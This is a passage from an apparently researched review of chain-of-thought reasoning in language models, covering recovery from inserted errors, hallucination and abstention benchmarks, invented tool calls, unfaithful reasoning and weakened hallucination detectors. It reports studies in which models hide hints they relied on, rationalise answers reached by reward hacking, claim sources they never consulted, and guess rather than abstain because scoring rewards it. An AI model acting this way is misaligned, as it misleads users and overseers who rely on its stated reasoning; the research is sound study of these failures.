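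Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how nine open reasoning models respond to changes in their own chains of thought. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. The model then continued from that point eight times. The results below are for mathematics, with the change made 10% of the way through the chain.

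| Change to the chain | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 99.4% | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong step | 99.4% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| False mathematical fact | 99.6% | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | 84.7% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| Start of a chain on another topic | 96.6% | 48.7% | 82.5% |

A wrong step or false fact made almost no difference to the two larger models. Even the smallest model scored only 2 to 4 points lower than after a correct step, so most of its failures had little to do with the error. Irrelevant text was more disruptive than false statements. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B answered 99.1% correctly after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them, while the smallest model fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

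The models often recovered by expressing doubt. Sentences such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right" became much more common just after a change and returned to their normal level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing a correct chain removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, reached 77.9% accuracy after an early paraphrase and 93.3% after a correct step from another model. This suggests that doubt helps, although paraphrasing also changes other things about a text. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step on the logic problems raised the recovery score by only about a point, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

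Recovery also takes extra text. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the chain 9–32% longer on average. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much, but it also did so after a correct step. Unrelated Wikipedia text more than tripled the average length across all nine models.

Results may well be worse in ordinary use. The models had already solved every problem, and most of each chain before the change was their own correct work. Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The supposedly incorrect step says that the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is right.

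The false facts were also mathematical, so a model could often refute them by calculating or by rereading the problem. It can't do that with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Unless it can look the capital up, it has to rely on the same weights that produced the claim.

### When the whole chain is wrong

Yang and colleagues got much less encouraging results with some of the same models. They started the model's thinking with a long passage of unhelpful reasoning, rather than changing one step, and let the model continue. Some passages were contentless rambling, and others solved an unrelated question or a slightly altered version of the right one. There were also incorrect passages, which addressed the right question but came from a weaker model that had answered it wrongly.

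Without these passages, the five R1-Distill models averaged over 70% on problems in mathematics, science and coding. Every type of passage lowered their accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. Telling the models to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" added 15 to 34 points when the passage was incorrect or was a complete solution to an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

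Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70B model had received the opening of an unrelated solution. In 29 of them, the model paused to reconsider at least once, but it checked only details of the unrelated problem. Larger models were not safer, since the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest after these short openings.

The two studies tested several of the same R1-Distill models, so their results probably differ because of what the researchers inserted. Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's own correct work and added one bad step that conflicted with it. Yang and colleagues gave the model a complete line of reasoning with no correct work to return to, often on harder problems. A reasoning model can usually recover from an isolated slip or a false mathematical statement, but it is much less likely to abandon a misreading of the question or a wrong solution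 that is internally consistent.

A model can recover from an error without correcting it in the written chain. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when researchers insert an error into the chain, reasoning models often give a correct final answer even though the chain remains wrong.

Errors that models make on their own are harder to study, because someone first has to find them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked for failures in unaltered chains and counted how often the final answer was still right. On VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles, reasoning models still answered correctly in 23.0% of these cases, two to three times the rate for models without reasoning training. On MathVista, which combines mathematics with images, they did so in 45.9% of cases, about the same as the other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning,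 the models without reasoning training recovered more often. These rates are far below the strongest models' 99% recovery rate after an inserted error, partly because models make most of their own mistakes on problems they find hard.

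## When reasoning produces more false answers

When a model has never learned a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, extra reasoning steps add no evidence about it, and the truthful response is to abstain. Researchers have observed that the steps can still help by revealing that nothing the model recalls settles the question, but they can also lead it to give a plausible date when its direct answer would have been "I don't know".

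### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions twice, first directly and then after thinking:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| After thinking | 50 | 30 | 20 |

After thinking, the model declines 25 fewer questions and gives 10 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, rises from 40% to 50%, but the number of false answers doubles from 15 to 30. This is an improvement if judged by accuracy alone, but someone who believes every answer would come away with twice as many false beliefs.

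After thinking, the model's hallucination rate is 30%, 38% or 60%, depending on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, of the questions it attempted, or of those it failed to answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual knowledge, uses the last definition, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. A model can lower that rate without answering more questions correctly, by declining more often.

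Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers. Both models use a chain of thought, so its presence can't explain the difference.

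### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-k$ for a wrong answer. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)k$$

by answering. This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Most tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer ($k = 0$), so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of about −0.99, and answering scores better than abstaining on average only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

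Kalai and colleagues calculate the penalty needed to make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, which is $t/(1-t)$ points per mistake. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust when it abstains. They also want the main benchmarks to do this, rather than separate hallucination tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds no answer.

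This argument is about what a score-maximising model would do. It explains the behaviour of actual models only if developers train or select them on similar scores. Developers often do this when they use reinforcement learning for reasoning, since the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right.

### Correct answers that thinking spoils

Researchers can again compare the same weights with thinking on and off to separate the effect of writing a chain of thought from the effect of training.

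In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded whether five Qwen3 models answered each TriviaQA question correctly with and without thinking. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from their results.

| Model | Wrong answers that thinking corrected | Right answers that thinking spoiled | Spoiled answers as a share of those right without thinking |
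|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

Thinking raised accuracy at every model size, in line with the gains in recall described earlier. But these were net gains, and many answers changed in each direction. With thinking, even the largest model missed one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

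Wang and colleagues call these losses thinking-induced hallucination. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The chains in such cases often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". In the mathematics experiments of von Recum and colleagues, similar expressions of doubt often preceded a recovery, because the model could go back and check the step. On a factual question like this one, the model has nothing to check its first answer against, so doubt can just as easily lead it to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

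Some of the change is probably chance, because the models sample their answers and a few would differ between any two runs with the same settings. The grading also has only two outcomes, so a model that reasoned about a question and then declined to answer would count as wrong. The table therefore doesn't give a hallucination rate in the sense used above.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to turn thinking on only for questions where it would help, but this did worse than leaving thinking on all the time. Averaged over six sets of factual questions, Qwen3-4B scored 21.5% with the classifier and 22.8% with thinking always on. Further reinforcement learning worked better. The model answered each question six times with thinking and twice without, and the training scored each answer relative to the group's average, which discouraged chains that did worse than the direct answers. This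 raised the average to 25.5%, compared with 23.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. The method helps a model keep more of its right answers, but it doesn't teach the model to decline when it doesn't know, because the reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including declining to answer.

### Longer thinking about unanswerable questions

Researchers study abstention directly with questions for which any definite answer would be wrong or unsupported. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, others rest on a false premise, and many omit essential information. For example, an owner asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science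 problems by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

The open reasoning model s1.1, which has 32 billion parameters, was tested with thinking limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention rate stayed about the same on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. A reasoning version of Llama showed the same pattern, while the results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

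For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 invented terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated or happened, and where. Because there is nothing to know about these terms, they counted every response except an abstention as a hallucination.

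GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question:

| Question about an invented term | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% |

The figures cover only runs that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If most of the unfinished runs would have ended in false answers, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Still, there is no sign here that a larger reasoning budget raises the rate of false answers.

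Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but this comparison is weaker because the models come from different families. Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, made up a meaning for 87% of the invented terms, more than any reasoning model in the study.

The two benchmarks also pose different problems. When a word problem lacks a number, a longer chain gives the model more chances to assume one and continue, as Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning models often did. With an unfamiliar term, a longer chain may instead give the model more chances to try to recall it and fail. This difference would fit both sets of results, although neither study tested it.

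### Calls to tools that do not exist

Many models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a clock, a calculator or a database. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. If the right tool is missing, the model can invent one. For example, when asked for the current time in Park Forest Village, it may write a call to a made-up function named "get_current_time" and then make up the output.

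Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with queries built around 296 tools, none of which was available to the model. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

| Model | Thinking | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
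|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 8.8% | 50.7% |

All four differences are in the same direction, but only the one for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool is large. The smallest is 1.3 percentage points, or about four of 296 queries.

### What training changes

The effects of training are much larger. Yin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hallucinated a tool in 34.8% of cases when it had none, and used reinforcement learning to improve its tool use. The rate rose to 41.4% in a version that learned to call tools directly and to 90.2% in one that learned to think before each call. With an irrelevant tool available, the second version hallucinated every time. Training on GSM8K mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rates, so practice with tools can't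 be the whole cause.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase, because the data, reward and settings were otherwise the same. But the version that learned to think also improved much more on ordinary tool-use problems. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct version reached only 0.28. The thinking version may have invented more tools partly because training had a stronger effect on it overall. The experiment also compares two trained models, rather than one model with thinking switched on and off. When Yin and colleagues switched thinking on in Qwen3, the increases were mostly small.

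Kirichenko and colleagues found that training had a similar effect on abstention. They compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was trained from, which rules out differences in size and pretraining. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training emphasises. The reasoning models also wrote chains of thought and the originals did not, so this figure combines the effects of the training and the written reasoning.

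Tülu 3 is a series of open models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training, so researchers can measure how abstention changes from stage to stage. The first two stages taught the model to follow instructions and to produce responses that people prefer. Abstention generally improved during these stages, except on questions that left out needed context. It declined in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers. The scoring argument predicts this decline, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but they did not train a model with a different reward to test it.

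Reasoning training doesn't always lead to more false answers. When OpenAI released SimpleQA, it found that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may have used their reasoning to identify questions they couldn't answer. A later example is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained 52% of the time. How a model is trained to respond when it is uncertain seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

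Training a model to hallucinate less can also make it worse at using tools. Yin and colleagues gave their worst model further training on pairs of responses where the preferred one either admitted that a tool was missing or correctly used a tool that was present. Its hallucination rate when no tools were available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool-use problems also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

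### Doubt that stays in the chain

A model can show signs of recognising that a question has no answer and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues normally judged only the final response. When they let the judge read the chain of thought as well, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

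The questions about invented terms show something similar from the model's answers alone. When asked whether an invented term existed, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort wrongly said yes only 4.1% of the time. But when the question assumed the term existed and asked where it came from, the model supplied an answer 72.7% of the time. A user who is unsure whether something exists should therefore ask that before asking anything else about it.

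Instructions can get a model to express some of this doubt in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when a model should not give a definite answer. It made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often without causing many unnecessary refusals. Yin and colleagues had much less success with the model they had trained to think before calling tools. Telling it not to use any tool it had not been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The two prompts addressed different problems, but the contrast suggests that an instruction can do little against a habit that training has strongly reinforced.

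A response that declines to answer can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that correctly declined to answer a question about an invented term, and 11 of them included a false claim about something related.

### From PersonQA to current models

The idea that reasoning makes models hallucinate more became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety and testing document published with them, included results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people:

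| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 gave more right answers than its predecessor, o1, but also hallucinated about twice as often. If the rates of right answers and hallucinations are both shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer about 37% of them and o3 about 8%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures. The software developer Willison (2025), who reproduced the table on his blog, found the rise in hallucinations interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. All three are reasoning models, so the results show a change between generations rather than the effect of turning reasoning on.

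The more recent benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) started with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer loses 1 point and answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. At its launch in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By November 2026, the best score was 54, even though a revision had removed questions that had become too easy.

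The leaders differ depending on the measure:

| Measure, November 2026 | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

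The missing figures follow from the definitions. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon must have answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and given no answer or only a partial one to the rest. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points, which suits someone who wants answers only above 75% confidence, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

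A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of how much a model knows. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%. Models that use reasoning can also have low rates. In April, reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 had the two lowest, 17% and 22%, according to Artificial Analysis.

Developers report the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions answered without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Progress was clearer in Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with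 Sonnet 4.6.

These figures are much weaker evidence of what thinking contributes at run time. The leading net scores and accuracies come from models at high effort settings, and Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy differed by only one point between its two best settings. Kalai and colleagues say that GPT-5, released in 2025, has significantly fewer hallucinations, "especially when reasoning". The PersonQA results led many people to expect the opposite, but the claim fits the evidence that a model's training largely determines whether it uses its reasoning to find a reason to abstain or a plausible answer.

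## Why convincing steps are weak evidence that an answer is right

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer usually has no answer key and can only judge whether the steps look right. The third premise in the case for chain of thought was that a model or a reader will notice mistakes in the steps. Checking the steps helps only to the extent that the steps behind wrong answers look different from the steps behind right ones.

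Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $C$ means that a reader finds the steps convincing, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid C)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid C)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(C \mid \text{right})}{P(C \mid \text{wrong})}$$

How strongly convincing steps suggest that an answer is right depends on how much more often they accompany right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model writes convincing steps for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right before we read its steps, finding them convincing raises that chance to only about 53%.

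### Three properties that come apart

Steps are correct if their statements are true and their inferences valid. They are faithful if they reflect what actually produced the answer. Neither property settles whether the answer is right, as these invented cases show:

| What the model does | Steps correct? | Steps faithful? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 42 and 14 to get 54, then halves it | No | Yes | No |
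| Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists nine kings of Nepal correctly, then names the wrong man as the tenth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copies the right answer from a leaked key, then writes a textbook derivation | Yes | No | Yes |

In the example of the kings, a model can name nine correctly and still get the tenth wrong, because the nine names don't imply the tenth. Gekhman and colleagues often found correct steps followed by a wrong answer on SimpleQA-Verified.

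Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to judge by reading. A model can write the same derivation, word for word, whether it used the steps to reach the answer or copied the answer first. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing part of the prompt or the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this work to two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these features swayed models' answers even when the chains never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues edited the chains of Claude models, for instance by cutting them short or inserting mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks.

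*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the hint method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, while others presented the answer as information the model had gained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what it used.

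Training Claude to make more use of its chain of thought on hard mathematics and coding problems at first increased how often it mentioned hints it had used. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, which is wrong, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

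In real questions, the user's own opinion is a more common hint than a leaked answer key. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, including this one. The models mentioned the user's suggestion in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, they mentioned it in only 35.5% of such cases. Across all hints, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did.

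A reader who sees only the explanation in the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

Unfaithful reasoning can also occur when the prompt contains no hint. If a model says that one river is longer than another, says the opposite when the question is reversed, and gives plausible steps both times, something other than those steps probably decided at least one of the answers. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings like this.

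### Disputes over the measurement

These percentages depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that expressed the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an acknowledgement, since a chain can mention a hint in passing without giving it as a reason.

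*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) challenges the hint test itself, reporting that many chains that fail it pass other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models. When models were allowed to write more, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, so tight limits on length may explain some of the omissions. The paper also used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. It found that a hint could affect the answer through the chain even when the chain never mentioned it. For example, a hint might lead the model to write down only the considerations that favour option C, which might then lead it to choose C.

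In such a case the chain is a real cause of the answer, not a fabrication. But it would still mislead a reader, who sees one-sided reasons and can't tell what made them one-sided. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims only that a chain isn't proven unfaithful by failing to mention an influence on the answer, not that all chains are faithful. Part of its evidence comes from experiments on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

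### When a model needs the steps

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without it. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their questions did not require a chain of thought. A model can choose option C because of a hint without writing anything down, but Greenblatt's four-fact questions showed that it can't do every long computation without written steps. If a model writes out the four facts and then answers correctly, the written facts very probably contributed to the answer.

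Dhoot (2026) tested how 11 models from six families respond to hints, repeating and extending earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but followed hints that took some computation to use at only about the baseline rate. These results fit the view that a model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing. They are weaker evidence about whether models would disclose a hard computation, because the models rarely followed the harder hints and so had little to disclose.

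Some chains are also more revealing than the hint studies might suggest. Dhoot quotes one in which Claude Opus 4.8 settles on option A and then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." That line gives readers good reason to distrust the argument for D.

A step can be necessary for reaching the answer and still be false, like the sum 42 + 14 = 54. The text also doesn't always describe the computation. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, it was only a row of dots. An error in a faithful chain is likely to have affected the answer, so faithfulness gives readers a reason to check the steps, but they still have to find the error themselves.

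### Automatic detection

Software can look for signs of uncertainty that a reader can't see. A simple detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, since a model that is guessing tends to spread probability over several of them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to these signs when the model writes reasoning steps before answering.

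One of their examples is the question of when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The model answers "during the summer", but the Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter. When the model answers directly, the detector gives the answer a high hallucination score. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes several steps about the Earth's orbit and gives the same wrong answer, but the detector gives it only an average score.

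To see how general this was, Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with multiple-choice questions. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is no better than a coin flip, and 100% is perfect separation.

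| Model | Question set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 71.8% | 64.2% |

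In every row, the model makes fewer mistakes with written steps, but its probabilities are less useful for spotting the ones that remain. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama's errors fell from about 111 to about 27 out of 1,172. A user who believes every answer is clearly better off with the steps, but one who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to look up gets less help from them.

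AUROC may have dropped because writing steps makes the model more confident in its wrong answers, or because the steps fix the mistakes the model was least sure of and leave the ones it was already confident about. The AUROC for Llama on ARC-Challenge with steps is imprecise because it rests on only about 27 wrong answers, but MMLU has over 14,000 questions and shows a decline too. Llama's accuracy on MMLU is surprisingly high, given that *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* reported 65.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of these changes is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

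In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on open-ended questions and news summaries, comparing direct answers with three styles of step-by-step prompting. AUROC fell with step-by-step prompting in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If the steps made no difference, chance alone would produce a fall in about half, so the tendency is moderate.

In Cheng and colleagues' assessment, methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement held up best. Of these, EigenScore got worse in 48 of its 96 combinations and SelfCheckGPT-NLI in 56. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which relies partly on a model's own judgment, got worse in 68. A detector based on the model's attention got worse in only 41, but it got worse in all 12 combinations for one way of scoring the summaries.

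Asking a model how certain it is can give misleading results when the model writes out reasoning steps. In one example, a model was asked about Walter Matthau's first film and prompted to break the problem into parts. It wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, though it had consulted neither. Its answer was wrong, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling occasionally produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, and the disagreement between answers was a sign of a problem.

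Three of the four models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues could not test the largest models, or closed ones such as GPT-4o, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect.

### Why the probabilities rise

According to *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), convincing steps are weak evidence because a model bases its answer on the text it has already written. Once a chain has said that an object is 3 inches long, the model is almost certain to answer "3", even if the object is actually 2 inches long. The answer's probability then measures how well it fits the chain rather than how likely it is to be true.

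Researchers compared models' confidence on each of a set of questions about images, with and without written reasoning steps. Confidence tended to rise with the steps even on questions the model got wrong both times. So the fact that steps fix some easier mistakes does not fully explain why low confidence became a less useful warning of errors.

They then replaced every mention of the final answer in the chain with a blank marker and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On a set of questions that require outside knowledge, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.50 without steps and 0.14 with them. Blanking out the answer brought the score back to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The score generally fell further for a version of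 the model with reasoning training than for the prompted one, so the problem is not limited to prompting.

Evidence of the error may still exist elsewhere in the model. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small models. The average AUROC was 78.3% for direct answers and 80.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. The selected neurons changed between the two conditions, which suggests that the steps moved the signal rather than erasing it. The success of Yuan and colleagues' classifier supports the same conclusion. But these classifiers need access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong. They also perform worse on subjects they weren't trained on. When Vaddi and Vaddi applied a classifier to a different subject, such as law instead of general knowledge, the average AUROC for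 direct answers fell to 56.3%.

### What visible reasoning does to readers

People reading an answer can't see the model's probabilities or neurons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second, which is the fraction in Bayes' rule for a reader who accepts an answer.

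| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full chain of thought made people accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and the 4-point rise could easily be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

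The chain was weak evidence that an answer was right, since a ratio of 1.39 raises an even chance to only 58%. Participants who found a chain helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer accepted that answer 86.7% of the time, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If they had accepted every answer, 50% would have been wrong. Participants judged 66.7% of answers correctly when they found the chain unhelpful, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful, because they rejected most of the answers with unhelpful chains.

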